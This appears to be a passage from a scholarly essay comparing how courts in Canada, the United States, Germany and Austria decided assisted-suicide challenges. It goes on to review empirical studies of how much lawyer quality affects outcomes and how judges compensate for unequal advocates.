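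The judges in Luxembourg issue a single judgment without dissents, so when they disagree with the Advocate General, the Advocate General's opinion is often the only public statement of the opposing case from inside the court. In 2013, for example, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen advised that people had no general right to make Google remove links to old but accurate information about them. A year later, the judges decided that people did have this right in some circumstances. *An Econometric Analysis of the Influence of the Advocate General on the Court of Justice of the European Union* (Arrebola, Maurício and Jiménez Portilla, 2016) estimates that the court was about 67% more likely to annul an EU measure when the Advocate General recommended annulment. The Advocate General may have influenced the judges, or good lawyers reading the same file may simply tend to agree.

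The Luxembourg and German judges both read opposing submissions, and none of these courts relies on a lone investigator. Constitutional courts in inquisitorial countries can be more adversarial than their tradition suggests. In Austria, a reporting judge presents the case, but the judges may consider only the objections the applicant has raised against a law, which is close to the American rule of party presentation. At the Austrian hearing on assisted suicide, each side also brought its own experts, according to the constitutional court's judgment (Verfassungsgerichtshof, *G 139/2019-71*, 2020).

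### Five rulings on assisted suicide

| Ruling | Law challenged | Who supplied evidence and argument | Main ground of decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rodriguez*, Canada, 1993 | Ban on all assistance | The claimant, two attorneys general, outside groups on both sides | Nothing short of a ban would reliably protect the vulnerable | Upheld, 5–4 |
| *Glucksberg*, United States, 1997 | Washington State's ban on all assistance | The parties, in writing and without a trial; amici | American history and tradition contain no such right | Upheld, 9–0 |
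| *Carter*, Canada, 2015 | The same ban as in 1993 | The parties' witnesses, some of them cross-examined; more than 20 outside groups | Safeguards could protect the vulnerable with less restriction | Struck down in part, 9–0 |
| Germany, 2020 | Ban on assistance offered as a regular service | Complainants, parliament, invited associations, experts at a two-day hearing | The ban left people no real way to use their right | Struck down |
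| Austria, 2020 | Ban on all assistance and on inducing suicide | Four applicants, the government, experts from each side | Free choice about death deserves the same respect as refusing treatment | Ban on assistance struck down, ban on inducement kept |

In the American case, four doctors, three gravely ill patients and a non-profit organisation challenged Washington's law. The trial judge ruled for them on summary judgment, deciding the case on written material without hearing witnesses at a trial. The federal appeals court in the western United States then weighed the patients' interest in choosing how to die against the state's interests, much as the German judges did later. It found the ban unconstitutional for terminally ill, competent adults who wanted to use drugs prescribed by their doctors.

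The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this ruling in *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997) without repeating the weighing. It said that it begins such cases by examining the nation's history, legal traditions and practices. A right that the constitution does not mention gets special protection only if it is "deeply rooted" in that history, and the claimant has to describe it carefully. The majority described the claimed right as a right to commit suicide with another person's help and found that American law had nearly always rejected it. It then asked only whether the ban was reasonably related to legitimate aims, which included preserving life, protecting the medical profession's integrity and shielding the poor, the old and the disabled from pressure. The majority said it did not need to weigh these aims exactly.

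Six philosophers, including Dworkin and John Rawls, made the moral argument that people are entitled to make such personal decisions for themselves in an amicus brief to the justices. But the majority applied a test based on history, which gave it little reason to answer them. This fits Waldron's complaint about what courts reward.

All nine justices voted to uphold the law, but only five joined the majority opinion, and several of the others wrote separately. Justice David Souter was willing to weigh the interests but thought legislatures were better placed to resolve the disputed facts, such as whether Dutch doctors were following their guidelines. The majority cited a Dutch government study that found more than 1,000 cases in 1990 in which doctors ended a patient's life without an explicit request. No trial judge had heard the two sides question experts about that figure.

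The judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court heard experts themselves. Psychiatrists and suicide researchers told them that 80% to 90% of people who survive an unpremeditated attempt later consider it a mistake, and that depression, which even doctors often miss, is present in about half of suicides. The head of an assisted suicide association described how it had checked its clients. The court concluded from his account that the checks had often been opaque, and that the association had helped ill people die without looking at their medical records. His own testimony supported parliament's fear that these services did not protect free choice.

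Other evidence from the same hearing supported the complainants. One man said that an association's promise to help him, made before the ban, had let him accept his illness rather than kill himself at once. The experts confirmed that knowing help is available can prevent suicides, at least to a limited extent.

The judges accepted that parliament's fears were defensible but objected that the ban meant almost nobody could get help in practice. A friend could still legally assist, as could a doctor who did so only once, but few doctors were willing, and professional rules in much of Germany forbade them to. The judges held that the state must discourage suicides that are not freely chosen but may not block those that are.

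The Verfassungsgerichtshof's argument was shorter. Austrian patients may refuse treatment that would save their lives, and doctors may give a dying patient pain relief that risks hastening death. The judges saw no constitutional difference between refusing treatment and accepting help to die, as long as the choice is free. They said they did not have to weigh the protection of life against self-determination, because a person's right to life cannot become a duty to live. The government had argued that foreign experience was irrelevant to the case. The judges noted that social and economic circumstances influence such decisions and told parliament to provide safeguards, but they cited little evidence about how safeguards had worked anywhere.

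The two courts from the inquisitorial tradition therefore differed in how much they investigated, as did the two from the common law tradition. The Canadian trial judge examined far more evidence about foreign safeguards than the American courts did four years after *Rodriguez*.

### Why Canada changed its answer

Canada is the most useful case for separating the effect of argument from that of procedure, because its Supreme Court considered the same ban twice under the same basic procedure. Sue Rodriguez and Gloria Taylor, the main claimants in 1993 and 2015, had the same disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which gradually paralyses the body while usually leaving the mind clear. In both cases, outside groups argued on each side. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Rodriguez v. British Columbia (Attorney General) et al* (1993) lists disability organisations, right-to-die societies and a pro-life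 society among them.

The evidence had changed a great deal since 1993, when Justice John Sopinka, writing for the majority, noted that no other Western democracy expressly permitted assistance in dying. He concluded that there was "no halfway measure" that could reliably protect the vulnerable. By 2010, according to the Supreme Court of Canada, eight jurisdictions permitted some form of it, including the Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland and Oregon. The parties in *Carter* could therefore argue about how safeguards had worked in practice. Most witnesses gave evidence in writing, but lawyers cross-examined a number of the experts, some in front of the trial judge, Lynn Smith.

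This evidence bore directly on Sopinka's reason for upholding the ban. But the two courts also seem to have required different levels of safety. In 1993, the majority wanted a measure that could be relied on "with assurance", while in 2015 the judges asked whether a less restrictive system could substantially achieve the government's aim. Some of the change may therefore come from how much risk the judges would tolerate, which could not be settled with foreign data.

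The law had changed too. Canadian courts had developed the principle of overbreadth, under which a law is defective if it restricts people whom it has no reason to restrict. The government conceded at trial that not everyone who wants help to die is vulnerable, so once the judges had defined the ban's purpose as protecting the vulnerable, the ban covered too many people. In 1993, this argument was much less developed, and the majority did not regard the ban as a breach of the right to security of the person. The change in the law also made the evidence matter more, because once the claimants had shown a breach, the government had to prove that nothing milder than a total ban would protect the vulnerable.

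The judges were also different. Only Beverley McLachlin sat in both cases, and she had dissented in 1993. All five members of the earlier majority had left the court, so the reversal doesn't show that new evidence or better advocacy changed any judge's mind. The 1993 decision was so close that replacing one judge could have reversed it, although the later court's unanimity suggests that the reversal had causes beyond a single appointment.

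The later court was also more willing to overturn its own decisions. Koshan (2015), in *The Supreme Court's New Constitutional Decisions and the Rights of Farm Workers*, called the first weeks of 2015 remarkable for the number of Charter rulings, several of which overturned earlier decisions in important ways. Two of the cases she discusses alongside *Carter* concerned trade unions, so evidence about assisted dying in Belgium or Oregon could hardly have affected them.

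Informed opinion had also moved towards allowing assistance in dying. In 1995, most members of a Canadian Senate committee opposed changing the law because they feared abuse. Expert reports in 2011 and a committee of Quebec's legislature in 2012 recommended allowing assistance in some circumstances. Parliament had not changed the law, although it considered six private members' bills to decriminalise assisted suicide between 1991 and 2010.

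Rulings from other common law countries offer a rough check on how far the evidence alone could have determined the outcome. In *Fleming v. Ireland* (2013), Irish judges who knew of Smith's findings looked at much of the same foreign evidence, were not convinced that safeguards removed the danger, and upheld the ban. In 2014, according to the Canadian judges' summary, most members of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court accepted that a total ban breached the claimants' rights but found the evidence on safeguards insufficient, and left the matter to Parliament for the time being.

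The new evidence was therefore probably important in Canada, since it removed the stated ground for the earlier ruling. But four judges would have struck down the ban in 1993 without it, and it was not enough to persuade judges elsewhere. The Canadian result also depended unusually heavily on Smith's reading of the evidence. The nine judges in Ottawa asked whether Smith had made a clear and serious error, rather than reassessing the foreign evidence themselves. The German judges also deferred to someone else's assessment of the risk, in their case parliament's, but struck down the ban on other grounds.

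Austria's court reversed itself faster and with less explanation. In 2016, in a dispute about whether a group could found an association for self-determined dying, it had found the same criminal provision constitutional. When it reversed that position in 2020, the judges said that the earlier case came from a different type of proceeding and did not bind them, and that they no longer held any contrary view expressed in it. They did not point to new facts. Courts in either tradition can evidently change their answers quickly.

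### Coverage, consistency and later endorsement

The argument that a ban can lead people to kill themselves early came up under both procedures. In Canada, the claimants' witnesses said they had thought about doing this or had watched relatives do it, and the judges held that the ban therefore affected the right to life as well as liberty. The Austrian judges made the same argument, and the German judges heard it from a complainant and checked it with experts. The American majority did not use it in its reasoning. Here, the choice of legal test seems to have mattered more than who controlled the evidence.

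The German procedure did less well at representing people with disabilities. In Canada, groups could apply to take part, and disability organisations did so on both sides. The Council of Canadians with Disabilities defended the ban, while another group represented people with disabilities who supported assisted dying. The trial judge also considered the worry that doctors assume too readily that a disabled patient would want to die. The German judgment names 20 associations that were invited to send statements, whether or not they did so. None is a general disability organisation, though one represents patients and several care for the severely ill. A court that chooses whom to invite can forget a group, which may be less likely when groups are free to apply. But applying takes money and lawyers, while answering an invitation by letter largely does not.

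The German experts raised a concern that advocates can easily neglect, which is pressure that no individual intends. They said that public health cover in Oregon might refuse to pay for some treatments for terminal illness but still reimburse the cost of assisted suicide. They also said that care homes in the Netherlands openly offered assisted dying, and that some old people near the border had moved to homes in Germany. So at least the experts' testimony considered the man who fears becoming a burden ten years from now, although no lawyer represented him.

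The procedures may also have affected the scope of each ruling. The Canadian declaration covers competent adults with a grievous and irremediable medical condition that causes suffering they find intolerable, which closely matches Taylor's situation. The German complainants who wanted to die were also seriously ill, but the judges recognised a right to assistance at every stage of life, whatever the person's reasons. Hauptmeier (2020) reported for AFP that this surprised observers. A court that confines itself to the parties' dispute has less occasion to rule on healthy people. But the German judges based the breadth of the right on human dignity and said that the state may not judge a person's motives for wanting to die, so a German court with an adversarial procedure might have ruled the same way.

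Consistency also doesn't clearly favor either court. The Austrian judges thought it inconsistent to let patients refuse treatment while forbidding all help with suicide. In *Vacco v. Quill*, decided on the same day as *Glucksberg*, the American justices found the distinction rational, because a patient who refuses treatment dies of the disease. Both courts were trying to treat like cases alike, but they disagreed about whether refusing treatment is relevantly like getting help with suicide.

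The American court has since applied its historical test inconsistently. In 2015 the majority recognised a right to same-sex marriage and declined to follow *Glucksberg* in confining itself to history, but in 2022 the court relied heavily on *Glucksberg* when it overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Three new justices had joined in between, enough to change the majority, and that is a more obvious explanation for the inconsistency than adversarial procedure.

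As for later endorsement, Washington State's voters legalised assisted dying for the terminally ill in 2008, eleven years after the justices upheld the state's ban. The vote doesn't show that the justices were wrong, because they had decided only that the constitution left the question open, and they had encouraged the public debate to continue. On Waldron's view of judges and legislatures, this outcome might even count as the process working properly.

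In Canada, Parliament legalised assisted dying in 2016 for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable, and dropped that condition in 2021 after a Quebec judge struck it down. During *Carter*, the federal government had tried to introduce new evidence that access in Belgium had widened over time, and the judges replied partly that Belgium had a very different medical and legal culture. Opponents can fairly say that access then widened in Canada too. Supporters can reply that the wider law follows from the principle in *Carter* and that using it is not abuse. The prediction that access would widen was correct, but that doesn't settle whether wider access is bad.

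Some of those affected have rejected the ruling. The docket for the Supreme Court of Canada's *Lee Carter, et al. v. Attorney General of Canada, et al* records that in 2019 Roger Foley asked the judges to cancel the judgment, and that they dismissed his request. Foley, who has a severe degenerative disease, has said that hospital staff raised assisted dying with him when he wanted care at home. His complaint is about the kind of pressure that the ban was meant to prevent. One man's experience can't show how common such pressure is, but the later views of people in his position matter most in judging the ruling, and those who gave in to the pressure have died and can't report it.

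Austria's parliament passed a law on assisted suicide on 16 December 2021, according to the Australian Care Alliance, a group that campaigns against assisted dying. This is weak evidence of endorsement, because the judges had set the old ban to expire at the end of that month. Without a new law, assistance would have become legal with no special safeguards. In Germany, the ban ended immediately, and in 2023 the Bundestag rejected both bills that would have replaced it with rules.

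### Why the comparison cannot isolate procedure

Among the five rulings, the two that upheld bans are the oldest, and both come from common law courts. Other cases complicate two explanations this might suggest, that adversarial courts used to be more cautious or that opinion everywhere has changed. The Irish and British courts left bans in place more recently, and Colombia's constitutional court, in a civil law country, opened the way to assisted dying in 1997, the same year as *Glucksberg*.

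The constitutions differ as well. Germany's begins with human dignity, from which the judges derived a right to decide about one's own death. Canada's protects life, liberty and security of the person, and requires the government to justify any limit on them. The American constitution has no general clause requiring such justification. The laws in dispute also differed, since only Germany's ban left occasional help legal. If the German judges had applied the American test of history and tradition to the same case file, they might well have upheld the ban, because nearly all of their moral reasoning would have been irrelevant.

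Countries also choose judges in different ways. The American president nominates justices for life and the Senate confirms them. In Germany, each house of parliament elects half of the judges for a single twelve-year term. Election requires a two-thirds majority, so the large parties usually have to compromise. Judges chosen this way may be more moderate, or may share the outlook common to those parties. Either could affect how they weigh autonomy against protection, regardless of who presents the arguments.

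The rulings are not independent of each other either. Germany and Austria both belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, and judges in both countries relied on the same decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, which had recognised a right to decide how and when to die while leaving states wide freedom to restrict it. The Canadian judges discussed *Glucksberg*, and the German judges described the law that followed *Carter*. Later courts therefore had arguments and evidence that the earlier ones lacked, and two courts may have agreed partly because one had read the other's ruling. Five rulings with this many differences can show what is possible under each procedure, but we can't use them to estimate the procedure's effect, even roughly.

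Larger comparisons exist, but they don't measure the quality of the reasoning. *Comparative Constitutional Reasoning* (2017), edited by Jakab, Dyevre and Itzcovich, analyses 40 leading judgments from each of 18 courts, including those in Washington, Ottawa, Karlsruhe and Luxembourg. It records which kinds of argument judges used, such as appeals to the text, to precedent or to a law's purpose, and which concepts they invoked. These records can show that one court cites precedent more than another, but not whether a court overlooked a consideration that mattered or answered the losing side's best point. Spamann's laboratory comparison of common law and civil law judges has a similar limit, since it measured what influenced their decisions and how they wrote their reasons.

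To study the quality of judgments, lawyers from both sides could write the kind of list proposed for the laboratory, and coders who did not know which procedure the court had used could check each judgment against it. But the coders would be scoring published reasons, and Spamann and Klöhn's experiment gives reason to doubt that these always reveal what moved the judge. A thorough opinion from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, for example, may show only that the reporting judge's staff were diligent.

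## Unequal advocates in court and how judges correct for them

Countries differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of their court procedures, but the effect of a single lawyer is easier to measure. Some American courts assign defence lawyers almost at random, which is close to hearing the same case twice with different lawyers, and researchers have used this to estimate how much difference the lawyer makes. In the highest courts, which hear few cases but have the last word on many questions about rights, clients and lawyers usually choose each other, so the evidence there is weaker.

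### Good lawyers and good cases

Win rates alone can't measure lawyers' skill, because successful lawyers may just have better cases. Abrams and Yoon (2007) explain in *The Luck of the Draw* that clients want the best lawyer they can afford and lawyers want clients who are likely to win, so strong lawyers tend to get strong cases. A well-known lawyer can maintain her reputation partly by choosing cases carefully. The bias can also run the other way. If people in desperate trouble hire the most skilled lawyer in town, that lawyer may lose more often than a mediocre colleague with easy cases.

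Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between cases, such as the charge and the defendant's earlier convictions. But court records seldom show how believable the witnesses were or how strong the legal argument looked at the start. Assigning cases by lottery solves this problem because it gives every lawyer roughly the same mix of cases, even on features that nobody recorded.

The public defender's office in Las Vegas assigns felony cases to its lawyers at random, and Abrams and Yoon compared 76 of the lawyers. In Philadelphia, every fifth murder defendant who can't afford a lawyer goes to the city's public defenders, and a judge appoints private lawyers for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton 2012) relied on a defendant's place in this queue, because some defendants later changed lawyers for reasons that may have been related to their cases.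 *Make or Buy?* (Shem-Tov) compared co-defendants in San Francisco who had different types of lawyer. *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh 2026) studied Travis County, Texas, which assigns private lawyers in turn from an alphabetical list.

| Place | Cases | Lawyers compared | Difference in results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 11,866 felony cases, 2003–2005 | The 90th percentile of ability against the 10th | 14 percentage points fewer clients jailed |
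| Philadelphia | 3,157 murder defendants, 1994–2005 | Public defenders against appointed private lawyers | 19% fewer murder convictions, 62% fewer life sentences |
| San Francisco | Co-defendants in the same case | Public defenders against appointed private lawyers | 22% lower chance of prison, sentences 10% shorter |
| Travis County | 20,895 minor criminal charges, 2013–2022 | The 90th percentile of ability against the 10th | 6 percentage points more dismissals |

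These differences are large for something that should not affect guilt or punishment. Anderson and Heaton also analysed the Philadelphia cases with the older methods, which do not make use of the lottery, and found much smaller effects. Earlier studies that found little difference between types of lawyer may therefore have missed a real one.

The Philadelphia result has as much to do with money as with talent. The public defenders worked in pairs, with salaries, investigators and their own budget for experts. An appointed lawyer got a flat $2,000 to prepare a murder case for trial. In a comparable group of federal murder cases, the median preparation time was 436 hours. A lawyer who worked that long for the Philadelphia fee would have earned less than $5 an hour. In Las Vegas, the lawyers all worked for one office, so individual ability probably explains more of the differences there.

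Better lawyers are hard to identify in advance. In Las Vegas, clients of a public defender with ten years' experience spent 17% less time locked up than clients of one in her first year, but the lawyer's law school made no detectable difference. In Travis County, the better lawyers had slightly less experience and were less likely to have attended a top law school. Race, experience and law school together explained only 8% of the variation in quality. A judge who wanted to allow for a gap in skill, as in the worked example of unequal advocates, could not safely rely on credentials to tell which side had the better lawyer.

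Most of these lawyers also achieved their best results with prosecutors. About 90% of American criminal cases end in guilty pleas, and Abrams and Yoon suspect that differences in how lawyers plea-bargain explain part of the gap they found. Mikdash and colleagues found that the best lawyers helped Black defendants more than White ones, and that this extra benefit came from dismissals before trial. The lotteries show convincingly that lawyers change results, but they reveal much less about how much a judge's reasoning depends on who is arguing.

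### Persuading the highest courts

In the U.S. Supreme Court, lawyers argue directly about how the justices should read the law, though they are not randomly assigned to cases. Justice Harry Blackmun, who served from 1970 to 1994, privately graded the lawyers who appeared before him. In *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs (2006) compared his grades with all the justices' votes. They found that a justice was much more likely to vote for the side whose lawyer had received the higher grade, even after controlling for ideology.

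But a good grade may partly reflect a good case. A lawyer with the law on her side has easier questions to answer and will probably sound more convincing. Blackmun may also have given higher grades to lawyers he already agreed with, though Johnson and colleagues found that his grades did not simply follow his politics. McAtee and McGuire (2007), in *Lawyers, Justices, and Issue Salience*, used the same grades and got much the same results when they left out Blackmun's own votes. That doesn't settle the matter, because the other justices could also see which side had the better case. The political scientist Jeffrey Lax raised a different problem in *More on the persuasiveness of oral arguments* (The Monkey Cage, 2012). If an argument swayed Blackmun, his grade may exaggerate how good it was. Lax thought this would make the effect of good argument look smaller than it is.

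A lawyer's record of earlier appearances avoids some of these problems because it was fixed before the case began. In *Repeat Players in the Supreme Court* (1995), Kevin McGuire found that petitioners, the parties who ask the court to overturn a ruling, won about 65% of cases overall. They won 73% to 75% when their lawyer had more Supreme Court experience than the opposing lawyer, other things being equal.

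McAtee and McGuire's later figures concern the votes of individual justices. A justice who would otherwise vote for the petitioner 67% of the time does so 76% of the time if the petitioner's lawyer has argued three earlier cases and the opposing lawyer none. The figure falls to 58% if the opposing lawyer has that advantage instead. Most of the benefit comes from a lawyer's first few appearances. In a fuller model that controlled for ideology and the type of party, a lead of three cases to one added about five percentage points, while a lead of thirteen to eleven added about one.

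Experienced lawyers can still pick promising cases. According to SCOTUSblog, they have more often represented petitioners, who usually win anyway. To make the comparison fairer, Nelson and Epstein (2022), in *Human Capital in Court*, took only cases in which a private lawyer faced the federal government's lawyers, then matched veterans with first-timers in otherwise similar cases. The veterans were still consistently more likely to win. Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded, but the opponents were at least of similar quality.

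Studies disagree about how experience affects lawyers' success. Johnson and colleagues found that more experienced lawyers did worse after controlling for other factors, including the quality of the oral argument. McAtee and McGuire attribute this result to the data. Both teams had counted the same lawyers' earlier appearances, but the counts had a correlation of only 0.62, and McAtee and McGuire trust their own.

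*Does the Lawyer Matter?* (Szmer, Johnson and Sarver, 2007) examined 1,042 appeals to the Supreme Court of Canada from 1988 to 2000. A side whose lawyers were much more experienced than its opponent's was about eight percentage points more likely to win than one whose lawyers were much less experienced. A side with a much larger legal team was about ten points more likely to win than one with a much smaller team. The honorary title of Queen's Counsel made no difference. The type of party mattered more than any of these, as well-resourced parties such as governments were about 17 points more likely to win than poorly resourced ones such as individuals.

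The size of a legal team can also mislead judges. In a 2026 analysis, the law firm Lenczner Slaght found that larger teams were more likely to persuade the Supreme Court of Canada to hear an appeal. The firm notes that larger teams may do better work, but that hiring four lawyers may also signal to the judges that a case is important.

### Judges who have already made up their minds

Advocates should matter less to a judge who has firm views on the question. McAtee and McGuire illustrate this with *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), a dispute about the powers of the American national government. Chief Justice John Marshall liked one lawyer's reading of the Constitution so much that he adopted it in his opinion. But Marshall already believed firmly in national power, and he would probably have ruled the same way even if the lawyer had argued badly.

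To test the idea, McAtee and McGuire separated prominent cases, where the justices presumably cared a good deal about the result, from less prominent ones. Experienced lawyers had an advantage in the less prominent cases, whichever side they represented. In the prominent cases, neither experience nor Blackmun's grades had a significant effect, and the justices' politics mattered more.

This result is plausible but shaky. The difference between the two groups just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). The uncertainty is probably greater than that figure suggests, because the 954 votes came from little more than a hundred cases and the calculation ignores the fact that the justices in each case heard the same two lawyers. Prominent cases may also attract good lawyers on both sides, which would leave little difference in skill to measure.

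An average over nine justices can also hide an important effect. Suppose eight of them have fixed views and split evenly, while a better lawyer raises her chance of winning the ninth vote by 18 percentage points. Her average chance of winning a justice's vote rises by only two points, which a study of this size would easily miss, but her chance of winning the case rises by 18. In a 5–4 decision such as *Rodriguez*, one persuadable justice can decide the case.

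Some Canadian judges doubt that lawyers often change the result. In 2002 interviews described by Szmer and colleagues, one judge said that advocates add little because earlier courts have already defined the issues. Another estimated that in about three-quarters of cases it doesn't matter which side has the better lawyer, although a good one may affect how narrowly the court rules. But judges may not know what persuaded them. And an advocate who gets the court to write a narrow exemption instead of a broad right has achieved a great deal, which a count of wins and losses would not show.

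The Texas evidence suggests that lawyers affect the outcome more when the answer is less clear. The extra help that the best lawyers gave Black defendants was concentrated in charges that are difficult to prove, such as those that depend on what someone intended. Hard questions of value also lack clear answers, which probably gives lawyers more influence, but judges may hold strong views on them, which probably gives lawyers less. If advocates turn out to matter little in such cases, that is reassuring only if the judges were weighing the arguments themselves, since they may instead have ignored them.

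### Generous reading and free lawyers

The gap in skill is widest when one side has a lawyer and the other does not. American judges read documents written by people without lawyers generously, looking for the claim the writer was trying to make. In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), an elderly Illinois prisoner complained that sleeping on the floor of a solitary cell had made his foot injury worse. The lower courts dismissed his complaint, but the Supreme Court let him present evidence, holding the complaint to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers".

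Canadian judges have a broader duty to see that people without lawyers get a fair hearing. In *Pintea v. Johns* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada endorsed principles that describe this duty and revived a man's claim that had been thrown out after he missed court meetings.

Generous reading still leaves a large gap between people with and without lawyers. Netolitzky found in *The Walking Wounded* that people without lawyers rarely get Canada's Supreme Court to hear an appeal, although he identified no procedural obstacle. NSRLP, a Canadian research project on people who represent themselves, reported in *Finally Canadian data on case outcomes SRL vs represented parties* that 95% of them lost when an opponent with a lawyer asked the court to dispose of the case without a trial. Some of these people probably had no lawyer because every lawyer they asked thought the case was hopeless, so the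 figures overstate how much a lawyer would have helped.

The practice seems better suited to arguments about values than to disputes about facts. A judge can turn a clumsy argument about dignity into a good one by herself, but she can't supply a medical record that the claimant forgot to send. But the improved argument is partly her own, and its quality depends on how well she can state a view she may not share.

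Giving the weaker side a lawyer is a more direct remedy. Clarence Gideon, a Florida man accused of breaking into a pool hall, asked for a lawyer in 1961. The judge refused, and Gideon defended himself, lost, and went to prison. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963) that states must provide a lawyer for defendants who cannot afford one. At his second trial he had a lawyer, and the jury acquitted him.

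The constitution also requires the lawyer to be reasonably competent. Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a convicted person can get a new hearing by showing two things:

1. The lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness. Judges start from a strong presumption that it did not.
2. Without the lawyer's errors, there is a reasonable probability that the result would have been different.

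This test sets a minimum and does nothing about inequality among lawyers who meet it. A first-year public defender in Las Vegas would normally pass easily, even though her clients spend longer incarcerated than a veteran's. The second requirement would also be hard to apply to a question of value. A court can roughly estimate how a missing alibi witness would have affected a jury, but it would have much more trouble estimating how heavily a judge would have weighed a moral argument that nobody made.

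The right to a free lawyer mostly covers criminal cases, but challenges to assisted suicide laws are usually civil claims. Courts can help with the cost in other ways, as in *Carter*, where the Canadian judges ordered the losing governments to pay the claimants' full legal costs because the case was so important to the public. Such an order pays for the expert evidence and makes good lawyers more willing to take the next such case, but claimants get the money only after they win.

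### Judges who ask questions and look things up

A judge can also try to make up for a weak advocate by asking the questions the advocate should have answered. The best evidence that this works comes from an experiment on claims for unemployment benefit in Massachusetts. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evidence in Legal Assistance*, randomly offered some claimants free help from Harvard law students. The offer did not clearly raise their chance of winning, and it delayed their cases. One explanation they consider is that the hearing officials questioned people actively and helped unrepresented claimants tell their story. Another is that many claimants who did not get the offer found help elsewhere.

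The same researchers, with Hennessy, got a very different result in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), a study of tenants facing eviction in a more traditional Massachusetts court. All the tenants received some legal help, but a randomly chosen half were offered a lawyer to handle the whole case. About two-thirds of that half kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. The difference between the courts may explain why lawyers mattered much more in the second study, although the disputes and the lawyers also differed.

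Judges' questions don't always help the weaker side. SCOTUSblog reports that the justices now dominate oral argument at the U.S. Supreme Court. Shortly before he became chief justice in 2005, John Roberts looked at 28 cases and found that the side asked more questions lost 86% of the time. The justices may have been testing the weaker argument hardest, or attacking a position they had already rejected. Frankel's warning about a questioner who knows little of the case also applies, but it has less force on questions of value, where a judge can notice an argument's awkward consequences without inside knowledge of the case.

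Judges can also do their own legal research. Many European courts follow the maxim *iura novit curia*, "the court knows the law". The parties supply the facts and say what they want, and the court finds the legal rule, even if neither side has mentioned it. In *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), people living near a dangerous chemical factory first complained that the state had failed to inform them about the risks. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour under the right to respect for private and family life, which their original complaint had not expressly invoked, so they won despite a poor initial choice of legal argument.

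American judges go beyond the parties' arguments more often than their strict rule of party presentation suggests. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), Dollree Mapp's lawyer mainly attacked the obscenity law she was convicted under. The Supreme Court instead ruled that state courts may not use evidence that police seized illegally, a point an outside group had raised in a single paragraph.

A judge who relies on an argument neither side raised may get it wrong, and the side it hurts may have had no chance to reply. German civil procedure deals with this by requiring her to discuss the facts and the law with the parties, ask them to fill gaps, and give these hints as early as possible and on the record. If a party has obviously overlooked a point, she may normally base her decision on it only after mentioning it and letting both sides respond.

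The maxim helps less on questions of value. A judge who researches how the law treats assisted suicide can find a ruling or a consideration that both advocates missed, but she can't look up how much weight the consideration should have. She may also search harder for considerations that support the answer she already prefers, much as the partisan law students in Lind and colleagues' experiment searched hardest when their side was losing.

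Another safeguard makes the stronger advocate do some of the weaker one's work. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, if a lawyer knows of a binding ruling that directly contradicts her client's position, and her opponent hasn't mentioned it, she must tell the judge. Suppose a government lawyer defending a ban on assisted suicide knows of such a ruling, and the claimant's lawyer, in his first constitutional case, has missed it. She must disclose it, though she can still argue that it doesn't apply.

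This duty is far narrower than the one Frankel wanted, since it does not cover unhelpful evidence, rulings from other countries or good arguments for the other side. It is also hard to tell how well the duty works, because a breach normally comes to light only if somebody else finds the ruling.

A lawyer's duty to disclose binding rulings against her own side is practical because a ruling is definite, and she either knew about it or didn't. A duty to disclose the best moral argument against her side would be much vaguer, and a lawyer who had come to believe her own side could break it in good faith.

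### Advocates for a position nobody defends

When one side stops defending its position, a court can appoint someone else to argue it. In the early 1980s, the American tax authorities refused tax exemptions to private schools that discriminated by race. Bob Jones University, which banned interracial dating, challenged the policy. While the case was before the Supreme Court, the Reagan administration stopped defending the policy, so both parties wanted much the same result. The justices invited William Coleman, a prominent civil rights lawyer, to defend the policy as an *amicus curiae*. The Court agreed with him 8–1 in *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983).

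The court still does this. In *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025), the state agreed with a man on death row that his murder conviction was unsound, so the justices appointed a lawyer to defend the Oklahoma court's refusal to overturn it. This time the appointed lawyer lost, and the court ordered a new trial.

An appointed advocate gives the judges someone to question about the abandoned position and makes it harder for them to decide by default. Win rates are a poor measure of how well the practice works, because parties often abandon a position for good reason. The practice depends on the judges noticing that nobody is defending a position, which is easy when a government publicly changes its position and harder when both advocates have left out the same group of people.

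The Catholic Church had a standing official of this kind for about four centuries. When the Church considered making somebody a saint, the promoter of the faith, better known as the devil's advocate, had to find weaknesses in the evidence of miracles and holiness. Pope John Paul II removed most of this adversarial role in 1983. Another official, the relator, now supervises a detailed study of the candidate's life, somewhat like a reporting judge preparing a case in a European court.

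John Paul II went on to create 482 saints, far more than any pope before him. The increase doesn't by itself show that the devil's advocate had been keeping standards up, because the same reforms also required fewer miracles and the pope clearly wanted more saints from more parts of the world. There is also no independent list of saints to check the results against.

An appointed opponent may be less useful than a sincere one. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that groups came up with more and better ideas when one member sincerely disagreed than when a member played devil's advocate. In court, the difference may shrink if appointed lawyers come to believe in their assigned side, though a judge still could not treat their sincerity as evidence that they were right.

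### Panels, reasons and appeals

Higher courts use several judges, which protects the parties from one judge's peculiarities. It protects them less from a gifted advocate, because every judge hears the same performance, and majority voting magnifies a small influence that affects every judge in the same way. Suppose a case is evenly balanced, and a skilled lawyer has a 60% chance of winning each judge's vote. If the judges vote independently, she wins 60% of the time before one judge, 65% before three, and 73% before nine.

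Discussion among the judges may reduce this effect if one of them points out a flaw in the argument. It may also increase it if the advocate has persuaded the judge whom the others usually follow. A panel would offer more protection against a skilled advocate if different judges heard different lawyers argue the same side, but in court they all hear the same lawyers.

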